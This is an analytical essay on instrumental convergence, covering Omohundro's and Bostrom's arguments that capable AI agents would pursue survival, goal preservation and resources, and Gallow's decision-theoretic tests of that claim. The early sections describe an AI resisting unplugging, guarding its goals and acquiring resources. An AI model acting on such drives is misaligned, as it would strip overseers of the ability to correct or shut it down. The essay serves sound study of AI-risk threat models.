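# Sequential decisions and instrumental convergence: how later choices affect which first act an unknown set of desires favours

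## The convergence thesis and how it fares in a single choice

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. A stamp collector and a hospital builder can both use money, and both need to stay alive long enough to finish. Philosophers and AI researchers use the thesis to predict how a very capable artificial agent would behave when nobody knows what it wants. Some of them conclude that such an agent would be dangerous almost whatever it wanted.

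The thesis is harder to state precisely than one might expect, given how obvious it can look. Decision theory, the study of which acts are rational given an agent's beliefs and desires, lets us test it by drawing the agent's desires at random and seeing which acts come out best. The result depends a good deal on whether the agent makes one choice or a series of them. A single choice, the simpler case, gives the thesis very little support.

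### The thesis and its list of means

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, though the argument doesn't depend on chess. The robot will resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess once it is switched off. It will try to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would improve every future game. It will guard its goals, because changing them would set its future self to work on something other than chess. And it will try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

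Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro as a pioneer and gave the idea its usual form. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that an agent that had them would be more likely to reach its goal, for many different goals and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the statement almost word for word. He had doubts about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many purposes for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

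Bostrom's list has five entries. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. The second is goal preservation, because an agent is more likely to pursue its present goals in the future if it still has them then. Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software agents, which can copy themselves or switch bodies and may not care which copy survives. The third is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. The fourth is better technology, which lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. The fifth is resources such as matter and energy, which an agent can use to build or compute whatever it wants.

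Bostrom hedged several of these claims. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent, and intelligence takes time and storage. (The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain.) New technology takes effort to obtain, learn and fit in with the old. An agent with no easy way to expand may do better to keep its resources as they are. Bostrom's boldest claims are about the special case of a superintelligence with no serious rivals. One self-replicating space probe could give such an agent access to a large part of the observable universe, so the launch would be worthwhile even if the resources were only slightly useful.

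Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or computing the decimals of pi. He allows for small exceptions, since a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But on this view, an observer can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence alone. Sometimes there is other evidence, because designers may know which goals they built in, and a digital copy of a human brain may keep that human's motives. Where such evidence runs out, prediction has to rely on convergent means.

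### Having a thing and pursuing it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom's statement contains a bad inference. It moves from what we can call the convergent value thesis, that having power, technology, resources and the like would help an agent achieve most goals, to the convergent pursuit thesis, that it is likely to be rational for the agent to pursue those things. Gallow reserves the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim about pursuit, because an argument for danger needs that claim. Such an argument has to predict how an agent will act, and knowing what would be useful to the agent is not enough to predict that.

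Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. If he were a billionaire, the money might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it and would probably fail. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what the agent must give up for it, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could be doing. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) credits Gallow with this distinction between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue, and gives a different reason why the two can differ. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare for their own sake.

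Gallow thinks the value thesis is easy to defend, and trivially true on some definitions of "power". If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is instrumentally valuable, but so is a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, which nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek. Power in that sense also depends on the agent's ends, so someone who does not know those ends does not know what power would look like for that agent, or whether it would come at humanity's expense. Other writers define power as having more options. The value thesis is then no longer a tautology, and it may not be true in general, because extra options take time to consider and other people may resent the person who has them. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes the related point that Bostrom's argument needs an account of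 what it is to "promote" a goal.

Talk of incentives tends to obscure the difference between claiming that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them, which is plausible, and claiming that pursuing them is its best course, which needs further argument. "The agent will be incentivised to acquire resources" can mean either. Gallow has often heard people establish the first claim and then proceed as if they had established the second.

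One reply is that the gap closes for a superintelligence because its costs would be almost nothing, even for things that would take a human a lifetime. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs will be low has assumed something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis gives us reason not to do. That seems right, but it does not answer every version of the reply. With Bostrom's space probes, for example, the agent uses some matter and energy and gets back vastly more of both. Still, an agent could mind the delay or dislike launching probes, and the orthogonality thesis allows for such agents too. Bostrom does discuss many costs and exceptions when he covers the separate means, but his one-sentence statement of the convergence thesis leaves them out.

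### A model of unknown desires

The pursuit thesis might be true even though the inference to it is bad, so Gallow tests it directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown, describes a decision it faces, and asks which act its desires are likely to make rational.

In the model, a world is a complete way things might turn out, for all the agent knows, and there are finitely many worlds. A desire function D gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent's desires. Any assignment of numbers to worlds counts as a desire function. The set of all these functions is the space of all possible desires, which includes those of the sand counter and the hospital builder.

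Next come the acts. For each act A there is a probability P_A(W) that the world will turn out to be W, on the supposition that the agent does A. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to understand that supposition. Causal theorists ask what would result if the agent did A, while evidential theorists ask how probable W is given the news that the agent does A. The results below hold on both readings. The expected utility of A is the average of the numbers D(W), with each world weighted by its probability:

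EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W), summing over every world W.

If act A has a 0.3 chance of leading to a world worth 10 and a 0.7 chance of leading to one worth 0, its expected utility is 3, so an act certain to lead to a world worth 4 is better. Desires rationalise an act when it has the highest expected utility given those desires. Gallow assumes that the agent always chooses such an act.

The amount of detail in a world matters. In a grand-world decision, the worlds record which act the agent chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Any other decision is a small-world decision. Gallow adapts the terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. If the worlds record only whether the agent ends up with tea, then walking to the shop and ordering online may lead to the same world. If they also record how it got the tea, the two acts lead to different worlds, and the agent can care about the difference.

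Gallow mostly assumes grand worlds, on the ground that real agents act in a real world where all such differences exist. For example, an agent whose strongest desire is to calculate digits of pi might be able to put humanity's atoms to some other use, but prefer not to take time away from its calculations. A model cannot represent this preference if it leaves the act out of its description of the result. The assumption also means that two different acts never lead to the same world, so being rich by one route and being rich by another are separate outcomes, each with its own value.

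It remains to say how probable the various desires are. The orthogonality thesis says only which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, and possibilities do not come with probabilities attached. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent whose desires nobody designed is like a random draw from the whole space, though he admits that training for a task might well make some desires likelier than others. He calls desires randomly sampled when they meet these conditions:

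- Every world has the same expected value, μ. Nobody has reason to think that the agent will like one world better than another.
- The probabilities are symmetric about μ. A world is as likely to come out at least some amount x above μ as it is to come out at least x below.
- The values are independent. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others, however similar they may be.

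Gallow also assumes that the values vary continuously, so exact ties between different acts have probability zero. For one result, he needs the stronger assumption that desires are normally sampled, meaning that their values all follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

An act is convergent in this setting if there is a bias towards it, meaning that an agent with unknown desires has a probability above 1/n of choosing it from n acts. This is a weak standard, because if there are ten acts, one with a 12 per cent chance of being chosen meets it even though the agent will most likely do something else.

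Gallow assigns probabilities to desires but not to decisions, because he knows of no natural way to distribute them over all the decisions an agent might face. His general results therefore apply to any single decision that meets their stated conditions.

### Which acts desires can rationalise

Proposition 1 says that if two acts A and B differ in their expected consequences (P_A ≠ P_B), then infinitely many desire functions make A better than B, and infinitely many make B better than A. The proof builds them. Since the probabilities differ, there is some set of worlds X that A makes more probable than B does. Give every world in X the value x and every other world some lower value y. Then

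EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) · (P_A(X) − P_B(X)),

and both factors are positive. Any x and y will do so long as x is larger, so there is no end of such functions. Swapping the two acts gives the functions that favour B.

So for any act of grabbing resources, and any alternative with different consequences, some desires favour the alternative. These desires need not be strange. Gallow mentions an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping first to develop technology or stockpile materials would delay the milk.

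An act can beat some of its alternatives without beating all of them. Suppose that in a small-world decision the agent has, for each world, an act that is certain to bring it about, and also has one uncertain act that might lead to any of the worlds. If there are three worlds, worth 5, 2 and 2, and the uncertain act gives each a one-third chance, its expected utility is 3. That is better than two of the certain acts and worse than the third. No desires would make the uncertain act better than every alternative, because an average can never exceed the largest number in it, though it can tie for best if the agent likes all the worlds equally.

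This obstacle disappears with grand worlds. For any act A in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desire functions make A better than every alternative (Proposition 2). One such function assigns the value x to every world in which the agent does A and a lower value y to every world in which it does something else, so A has expected utility x and every alternative has expected utility y. In the grand-world version of the example, an agent that enjoys not knowing what is coming might choose the uncertain act for that reason.

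The construction is easy, since it amounts to giving the agent a desire to do A for its own sake. Gallow rightly treats these two propositions as preliminary, because nobody who believes in instrumental convergence denies that exceptions exist. The thesis is about what is likely, and assessing that requires the sampling conditions.

### Even odds between two acts

Proposition 3 is the most damaging result for the pursuit thesis in a single choice. If desires are randomly sampled, then for any two acts A and B, A is as likely to be better than B as B is to be better than A. When the acts differ in their expected consequences, ties have probability zero, so each act has a one-half probability of being better.

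Gallow's proof looks at the difference in expected utility between the two acts. Measure every world's value from μ, so that the average is zero, and write d(W) = D(W) − μ. The difference is then

Z = EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) · d(W).

Each d(W) is symmetric about zero and independent of the rest, and a weighted sum of such quantities is itself symmetric about zero. Z is therefore positive as often as it is negative. (Gallow shows the symmetry with characteristic functions, a standard device for handling sums of independent variables.)

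We can reach the same result more visually by pairing each desire function with its mirror image, which puts a world as far below μ as the original puts it above. The two functions are equally probable under the sampling conditions and rank any two acts in opposite orders. An agent is therefore as likely to prefer building a data centre to watering a garden as the reverse.

The proposition holds in small worlds as well as grand ones, whatever the acts are. If the agent makes only one choice, between two acts, there is no bias towards either, even if one secures enormous resources and the other throws them away, or one keeps the agent alive and the other destroys it.

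The same limit applies when there are more than two options. To be the best of several acts, A has to beat B, and when desires are sampled at random it does so only half of the time. So no act in a single decision has more than an even chance of being uniquely the best, provided at least one alternative differs from it in expected consequences.

### Uneven odds among three or more

Bias is still possible below that ceiling. Reversing a function that ranks A first gives one that ranks A last, so each act is best exactly as often as it is worst. With two acts, this means each is best half the time. With three, an act can also come in the middle, and some acts do so more often than others, so they are best less often.

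Gallow illustrates this with three bell curves, one for the expected utility of each act. The curves have the same centre but different widths, and the acts' chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. A simple case produces the same figures. Suppose there are seven worlds and the desires are normally sampled. Act A leads to one world for certain, B leads to either of two others with equal probability, and C leads to any of the remaining four with equal probability.

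A's expected utility is a single draw from the bell curve, B's is the average of two draws, and C's is the average of four. Averages stay closer to the middle than single draws because high and low draws partly cancel. So A is often very high, and just as often very low, while C tends to land between the others.

| Act | Leads to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one world | 38% | 24% | 38% |
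| B | two worlds, evenly | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| C | four worlds, evenly | 29% | 42% | 29% |

Each pair of acts is still at even odds, as Proposition 3 requires, so A beats B half the time and C half the time. But A tends to beat both or neither, because a very high draw for A beats both rivals and a very low one loses to both.

To put this generally one needs a measure of how concentrated an act's probabilities are. Gallow uses the magnitude

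‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. An act that leads to one world for certain has magnitude 1. An act that spreads its probability evenly over k worlds has magnitude 1/√k, so B and C above have about 0.71 and 0.5. Acts with a higher magnitude leave less to chance, in Gallow's phrase. The measure matters because, if σ is the standard deviation of each world's value, then the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ‖P_A‖. The magnitude fixes the width of the bell curve.

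Proposition 4 says that with normally sampled desires, in a grand-world decision, the probability that A is best rises with ‖P_A‖ while the other acts stay as they are. Number the acts from 1 to n, write m₁, m₂ and so on for their magnitudes, let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability that act 1 is best is then

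∫ φ(x) · Φ(x·m₁/m₂) · Φ(x·m₁/m₃) · … · Φ(x·m₁/mₙ) dx.

Here x is how far act 1's expected utility lies from the mean, in units of its own standard deviation, and each Φ is the chance that a particular rival act has a lower expected utility. Gallow argues that increasing m₁ increases each of these factors, and therefore the integral.

That step is not quite right as it stands, because when x is negative, a larger m₁ pushes act 1 further below the mean and makes each factor smaller. If the step were sound, it would also apply to two acts, where the probability is always one half by Proposition 3. The conclusion still holds for three or more acts, and pairing each positive x with −x repairs the argument. At x, the chance of beating all the rivals is a product of numbers above one half. At −x, it is the product of 1 minus each of those numbers. As m₁ grows, the larger product gains more than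 the smaller one loses, provided there are at least two rivals. With only one rival, the gain and the loss are equal.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for three acts. If their magnitudes are a, b and c, a standard formula for normal variables puts the chance that the first is best at

1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r = a² / √((a² + b²)(a² + c²)).

With 1, 0.71 and 0.5 this gives the 38 per cent in the table. If one act is certain and two others each spread their probability evenly over a hundred worlds, the certain act gets about 48 per cent and the others 26 each. The certain act's share stays below half however stark the contrast is.

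So leaving less to chance is a convergent means in a single choice, though Bostrom didn't list it. Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and gaining resources, technology or intelligence, and in some cases such gains may leave more to chance. An agent that improves its own mind cannot easily foresee what the improved mind will decide, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction would. These are judgements about particular cases, as Gallow acknowledges, and other cases may differ. For example, an agent that spends resources on making one result certain does leave less to chance. But the bias then favours the act because its result is certain, and would equally favour an act that used few resources and had an equally certain result.

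Proposition 5 adds a lower bound to the upper one. If desires are randomly sampled, then in a grand-world decision among n acts each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. That is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.1 per cent for eleven. The proof compares an act A with its rivals one at a time. By Proposition 3, A beats the first with probability one half. Beating one rival is, if anything, evidence that A's expected utility is high, so the probability that A also beats the next is at least one half, and the same holds for each later rival. Multiplying these n − 1 probabilities gives the bound. The argument needs grand worlds, which make the acts' expected utilities independent. In the small-world example above, the uncertain act had no chance of being uniquely best.

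An act's probability of being chosen is close to the floor when the act leaves so much to chance that its expected utility hardly varies from μ. It is then chosen only when the expected utility of every other act falls below μ, which happens half the time for each of them. If all n acts leave the same amount to chance and desires are normally sampled, each act is chosen with probability 1/n and there is no bias.

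### No later choice to prepare for

All five results concern an agent that acts only once. The worlds in the model can last any length of time and contain any number of later events, but the agent never chooses again. This matters in the formula for expected utility, where the probabilities P_A(W) are part of the decision and stay the same whichever desire function is drawn.

The single-choice model assumes that an act's chances of leading to each outcome are the same whatever the agent wants. This is harmless for an act like dropping a glass, since the glass breaks whatever the agent wants. But the result of earning money depends on the agent's desires, because an agent with money buys stamps if it wants stamps and coins if it wants coins. The model cannot represent this. If it gives "earn money" an even chance of ending in stamps or in coins, it gives the same even chance to an agent that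 hates coins.

Like the money, most of the things on Bostrom's list (survival, intelligence, tools and resources) are useful to an agent mainly because of what it can later decide to do with them. When an agent makes only one choice, no act can put it in a better position for a later one.

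## How a rational agent chooses over several stages

A decision tree adds later choices to the model by laying out what might happen, in order. At a choice point, the agent picks which branch to follow. At a chance point, events outside the agent's control determine which branch is followed, and each branch has a probability. Every complete path through the tree is a world, and the agent's desire function gives each world a value, as before.

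### A small tree

Suppose an agent can either accept a common stamp now, which it values at 5, or try to earn money. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and can then buy either a rare stamp, which it values at 10, or a rare coin, which it values at 2. If it fails, it ends up with nothing, which it values at 0.

Backward induction solves a decision tree from the end. At the last choice point the agent would buy the rare stamp, so reaching that point is worth 10. Setting out to earn money is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The common stamp is worth only 5, so the agent turns it down.

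A coin collector with the opposite tastes would also earn money first, but would end up with the coin. So the chance that earning money leads to a stamp is 0.8 for the stamp collector and zero for the coin collector. The single-choice model could not represent this difference.

The agent can also solve the same tree by comparing contingency plans. A contingency plan fixes in advance what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. This tree has three such plans: take the common stamp, earn money and buy the rare stamp, or earn money and buy the coin. For the stamp collector, their expected utilities are 5, 8 and 1.6 respectively. Comparing whole plans gives the same answer here as working backwards, but in some trees it does not.

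### Ulysses and the plan he would not keep

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that anyone who hears them wants to stay. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or sail unbound and decide what to do once he hears the song. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson draw this choice as a decision tree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Before he sets out, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. His second preference is to get home after the humiliation of being tied up, and his last is to stay on the island.

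A naive chooser starts on whichever path looks best now, without asking whether it will stick to that path later. A naive Ulysses sails past the Sirens unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and uses that prediction to choose its present act. A sophisticated Ulysses knows that he will stay on the Sirens' island if he is free to, so he has himself tied up.

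The economist Robert Strotz opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) with lines from this story. The paper is about a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and weights each pleasure by how far off it is. As time passes, the distances shrink and the weights shift, so the plan that was best on the first day generally stops being best, even if everything turns out as expected.

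For example, suppose a pleasure today counts in full, one tomorrow counts half and one the day after counts a third. Offered 10 tomorrow or 18 the day after, the consumer plans to wait, because a third of 18 is 6 and half of 10 is 5. When tomorrow comes, the 10 counts in full and the 18 counts half, which is 9, so the consumer takes the 10. This change of plan cannot happen if each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, because the passing of a day then changes all future weights in the same proportion. Strotz calls this the harmony case.

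Strotz saw two sensible responses for a person who knows they will not keep to a plan. One is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. The other is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which later writers call sophisticated choice. Strotz bound himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although nine would have earned him more interest. He thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also pay to keep options open.

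A resolute chooser picks the best contingency plan at the start and keeps to it, even where doing so no longer has the highest expected utility. Such a chooser would not need Ulysses's ropes to sail past the Sirens. Edward McClennen is a leading defender of this rule (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990). Steele and Stefánsson do not treat Ulysses as a case for it, since the song changes what he wants, but Gallow states the rule without an exception for changed desires.

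Gallow also points out that an agent able to fix an intention, and to stop its later self from revising it, would behave just like a resolute chooser. This holds only if being bound has no downside for the agent. Ulysses lost some dignity by being tied up, and an agent with randomly sampled desires might dislike being bound, or enjoy it. A sophisticated chooser treats binding as one more act in the tree, with its own value.

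### Paying to stay ignorant

The two rules can disagree even when the agent's desires stay the same. In Gallow's example, Pay for Ignorance, the agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 1 it can hand over 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can hand over 1 or none.

The agent knows that a predictor that is never wrong studied its program the day before, and gave it 100 paperclips in advance if the prediction was that it would give up the single paperclip at stage 2. The agent also knows that it will learn what the prediction was if it keeps its 90 paperclips at stage 1, but not if it gives them up.

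| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total, if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 90, stay ignorant | Pay 1 | 9 |
| Pay 90, stay ignorant | Pay nothing | −90 |
| Pay nothing, learn the prediction | Pay 1 | 99 |
| Pay nothing, learn the prediction | Pay nothing | 0 |

Gallow supposes that the agent is an evidentialist, who picks the act it would be most glad to learn that it had picked. An ignorant agent at stage 2 would be glad to learn that it pays, since that is evidence that it received the 100 paperclips and so has a total of 99, leaving aside anything it paid earlier. Learning that it keeps the paperclip would be evidence that it received nothing. This is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. An informed agent already knows what it received, so paying would give it no further evidence about that. It keeps the paperclip, because paying would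 leave it with 99 instead of 100, or one short if it received nothing.

A sophisticated evidentialist sees all this at stage 1. If it stays informed, it will refuse to pay at stage 2, the predictor will have foreseen the refusal, and the evidentialist will gain nothing. If it pays 90 to stay ignorant, it will later pay the extra 1 and gain 100 − 91 = 9, so it pays the 90. A resolute evidentialist compares the four plans in the table, keeps its 90 paperclips, hands over 1 when asked, and expects to gain 99.

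If an agent pays at neither stage, it made its mistake at stage 1 under the sophisticated rule and at stage 2 under the resolute rule. The agent's history also matters under the resolute rule. A resolute evidentialist that began at stage 2, already knowing the prediction and with no earlier plan, would keep its paperclip.

In this tree, it matters whether the agent is an evidentialist, although Gallow says that it doesn't. A causalist chooses by what its acts would cause, and nothing it does now can change a prediction made yesterday, so it pays nothing at either stage, whichever rule it follows. The rules lead a causalist to different results if the predictor studies the agent after it has settled on a plan, because a firm plan to pay then causes the award. A resolute causalist would end with 99, while a sophisticated one would end with nothing because it would know that it was going to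 keep its paperclip when the time came.

### Acting against a present preference

Sophisticated choice is the orthodox view, and Steele and Stefánsson adopt it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They question what it would mean for an agent to follow an old plan against its own preferences. If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, they argue, the description of the outcomes should include that, and the agent may then prefer to keep the plan. They suspect that defenders of resolute choice are thinking of later "choice points" at which the agent is not really free to choose, which would be a different problem.

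The social theorist Jon Elster, as Bruno Verbeek describes his view, goes further. He holds that preferring one thing to another means choosing it when offered both, so nobody can choose against a preference and Ulysses has to be tied to the mast. That settles the matter by definition, but Gallow's model ranks acts by expected utility, and an agent could have such a ranking and still act on an earlier plan. The dispute is over whether doing so would be rational. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a dilemma in which commitment can seem redundant if the option is the best one anyway, and irrational if it isn't.

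The main argument for resolute choice is that the resolute agent gets more of what it wants. It ends with 99 paperclips and the sophisticated agent ends with 9, though both have the same desires and start with the same information. McClennen argues that the later self has its own reason to keep the plan in such cases, because it too is better off than it would have been under sophisticated choice. The objection is that 9 paperclips is not an option at stage 2. The agent can have 100 or 99, and 99 is worse. A defender can answer that an agent who reasons this way never gets the 100. Both points are correct, so the dispute is over whether a rational agent compares the acts available now or the plans that were available at the start.

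Some people think these are two different questions. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, answers the one about plans. According to the online entry *updateless decision theory*, it selects the best policy for turning observations into acts, judged by the beliefs the agent had beforehand. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* argues against the proposal that such theories and their rivals answer different questions. Even if the proposal is right, we still don't know how the agent will behave, since at stage 2 the agent must either pay or not.

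### When the two rules agree

In many trees the dispute makes no difference. An agent that maximises expected utility will do the same thing under either rule, ties aside, if three conditions hold:

- It has the same desire function over worlds throughout.
- It updates by conditioning, which means that when it learns something, its new probabilities are its old probabilities given what it has learned.
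- The probabilities at a chance point depend only on what has happened up to then, and not on what the agent will choose later.

The proof works backwards through the tree. Let V be the value that backward induction gives to each point. At the end of a path, V is D(W). At a chance point, it is the probability-weighted average of V at the next points, and at a choice point, it is the highest V among the next points. The claim is that no plan followed from a given point has an expected utility above V at that point.

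This is obvious at the last choice points, where backward induction picks the best branch. Now take an earlier choice point and suppose the claim holds at every point after it. Whichever branch a plan takes, its expected utility is an average of its expected utilities at the points that follow. By the third condition, the weights are the same for every plan that takes that branch. None of the averaged utilities is above V, so the average is no higher than the one backward induction gives that branch. Backward induction picks the branch with the highest such average, so no plan can beat it at this point either. Repeating this step back to the start of the tree shows that backward induction selects a best plan.

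The first two conditions ensure that the agent will still agree when it gets there. With the same desires, and with beliefs it has updated by conditioning, it will calculate the same values at each point as it did at the start. In the stamp tree, for instance, switching from the coin to the rare stamp gains the agent 8 at the last choice point. It reaches that point with probability 0.8, so the same switch improves the plan by 6.4 at the start, from 1.6 to 8. A best plan therefore never asks the agent to do something it would then want to change, at any point it has a chance of reaching. (If two plans tie for best, the rules might pick different ones, but with randomly sampled desires the probability of a tie is zero unless the plans have the same expected consequences.)

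Steele and Stefánsson report Peter Hammond's related result that only a fully Bayesian agent, which maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning, can carry out whatever plan it judges best at the start of any tree. A variation on their lottery example shows how other agents fail. An agent will draw one of 100 tickets. If it draws one of tickets 1 to 34, it may choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on the others. Tickets 35 to 100 pay a fixed prize. Many people would plan to take the certain $2,400 if the fixed prize is $2,400, but to gamble if it is nothing. Once the agent has drawn a low ticket, though, it can no longer win the fixed prize, so it faces the same choice in both cases. An agent that considers only what can still happen will choose the same way in both and so break one of the two plans. McClennen used resolute choice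 to defend preferences of this sort. Updating by conditioning matters too, since Brian Skyrms showed that a sophisticated agent that plans to learn in some other way will choose a sure loss in some contrived trees.

Gallow's agent maximises expected utility, so for it the trouble must have another source. A predictor breaks the proof's third condition, that the agent could change a later choice without changing its chance of reaching that choice. In Pay for Ignorance, an informed agent with 100 paperclips loses one by paying, but its chance of being in that position depends on whether it will pay.

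Changing desires break the first condition. Ulysses ranks the remaining paths differently at the island than he did at the outset. The ranking of Strotz's consumer also changes over time, except in the harmony case. The change in desires does no harm if the agent still ranks the remaining options as before. The economics paper *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies cases in which tastes change but the agent never revises its plan.

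Desires about plans themselves cause a subtler problem. Suppose an agent wants to be the kind of agent that would retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating would be costly. If no attack comes, the same peaceful sequence of events is worth more to the agent if it really planned to retaliate. A resolute chooser can satisfy this desire because it would carry out the plan, but a sophisticated chooser cannot if it expects to back down. The proof requires values to depend only on the path taken through the tree, and here they also depend on the agent's plan.

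### A chain of choices as one choice

A resolute or self-binding agent faces a whole decision tree as a single choice among contingency plans. Gallow concludes that his results for single choices therefore apply directly. If so, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, each plan's chance of being chosen would have a lower bound, and plans that leave less to chance would be more likely to be chosen.

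The even odds carry over, since they hold in small worlds as well as grand ones. The other two results need more care, because they assume a grand-world decision, whereas different contingency plans can lead to the same world. In the stamp tree, for example, both plans that begin with trying to earn money end in the same world if the attempt fails.

The lower bound still holds if chance points meet the third condition above. Two plans then give any world they share the same probability, so the shared worlds cancel out in the comparison. A plan does better against any rival when the agent likes the plan's own worlds and dislikes the rest. Beating one rival is therefore still, if anything, evidence that the plan will beat the next, which is all the proof of the bound requires.

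The bias towards leaving less to chance does not hold in general. Suppose act R leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. Act L has a 0.9 chance of leading to one particular world and a 0.1 chance of letting the agent choose among ten others. Each of the ten plans that begin with L has a magnitude of about 0.91, against 0.71 for R, so each leaves less to chance. Yet with normally sampled desires, R is the best plan about 45 per cent of the time, and each of the others only about 5.5 per cent. The ten plans mostly depend on the same world, so they tend to be good or bad together, and when they beat R only one of them can be best. We could make the plans lead to different worlds by including the adopted plan in each world's description, but the agent could then have desires about plans, and the two rules might disagree.

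An observer usually wants to predict the agent's first act, and the probability of that act is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that begin with it. Here the probability of L is about 55 per cent, although each plan beginning with L is unlikely. A sophisticated chooser would choose L with the same probability, because this tree meets the three conditions. Whenever those conditions hold, the bias is the same size under both rules, although Gallow sees no reason to expect this.

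## Why more choices later make an early act more likely

The first act in a chain of choices determines which later choices the agent can make. Some first acts lead to many further choices and others to few or none. This difference can let an observer predict the first act better than chance without knowing anything about the agent's desires. Gallow demonstrates this with a small game called Take or Wait.

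### Take or Wait

On the first day, the agent can take prize a, which ends the game, or wait. On the second day it can take prize b or wait again, and so on through a list of n prizes. If it turns down all the others, it gets the last prize. Each world consists only of the agent's choices and the prize it receives, so there is one world for each prize.

A resolute chooser compares n contingency plans at the start: take a immediately, wait one day and take b, wait two days and take c, and so on. Each plan is certain to lead to its own world, so no plan leaves more to chance than another, and with normally sampled desires each has a 1/n chance of being the best. Only one plan begins by taking a prize, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten prizes.

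A sophisticated chooser works back from the end and finds that waiting on the first day is worth as much as the best of the remaining prizes. It therefore waits if

max(D(b), D(c), …) > D(a).

Prize a has even odds against each of the other prizes, but it is worth taking on the first day only if it beats all of them. It has a one in ten chance of being the favourite, so the probability of waiting is again 0.9. Both kinds of chooser take prize a if it is their favourite and wait otherwise, so the two explanations describe the same event.

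The result can hold even when any two plans, such as taking a and holding out for g, are equally likely to be the better one. In the online discussion of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader pointed out that almost all of the best plans could begin with the same act even though no plan is more likely than any other to be the better one when two are compared. The reader suggested defining convergence in terms of first acts, and Take or Wait shows why that makes a difference.

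Counting plans is the more fragile of the two explanations, because the count depends on what we call a plan. The n plans above specify what to do only at choice points the agent could reach by following them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses strategies, which specify what to do at every choice point in the tree, including those the strategy itself rules out. Ten prizes give nine choice points and so 2⁹ = 512 strategies, leaving aside those that choose at random. Half of them take prize a on the first day and differ only at later choice points, which the agent never reaches. Treating all 512 as equally likely would wrongly put the chance of waiting at one half, because these 256 lead to the same world and always tie. Plan counting gives the right answer in Take or Wait because there is one plan for each world and the worlds are on an equal footing.

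In this game, the probability that the agent waits depends on how many outcomes it can still reach, not on how many later choices it has. If waiting led to a single day on which the agent could pick any of the other nine prizes, it would have one later choice instead of eight, and it would still wait with probability 0.9. Gallow, by contrast, describes the bias as favouring acts that are followed by more choice points.

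### What the prizes need to have in common

The figure of 1 − 1/n holds whenever ties have probability zero and swapping the values of two prizes never changes how probable a desire function is, because each prize is then equally likely to be the favourite. The values don't have to be independent or drawn from a normal distribution. For example, agents might differ in how much they like prizes in general, so that learning that an agent loves b makes it more likely that it loves c. This difference moves all the values up or down together, so it doesn't change their ranking. Tarsney's models assume this kind of symmetry but not independence, because he wants to assume only what ignorance about an agent's goals clearly justifies.

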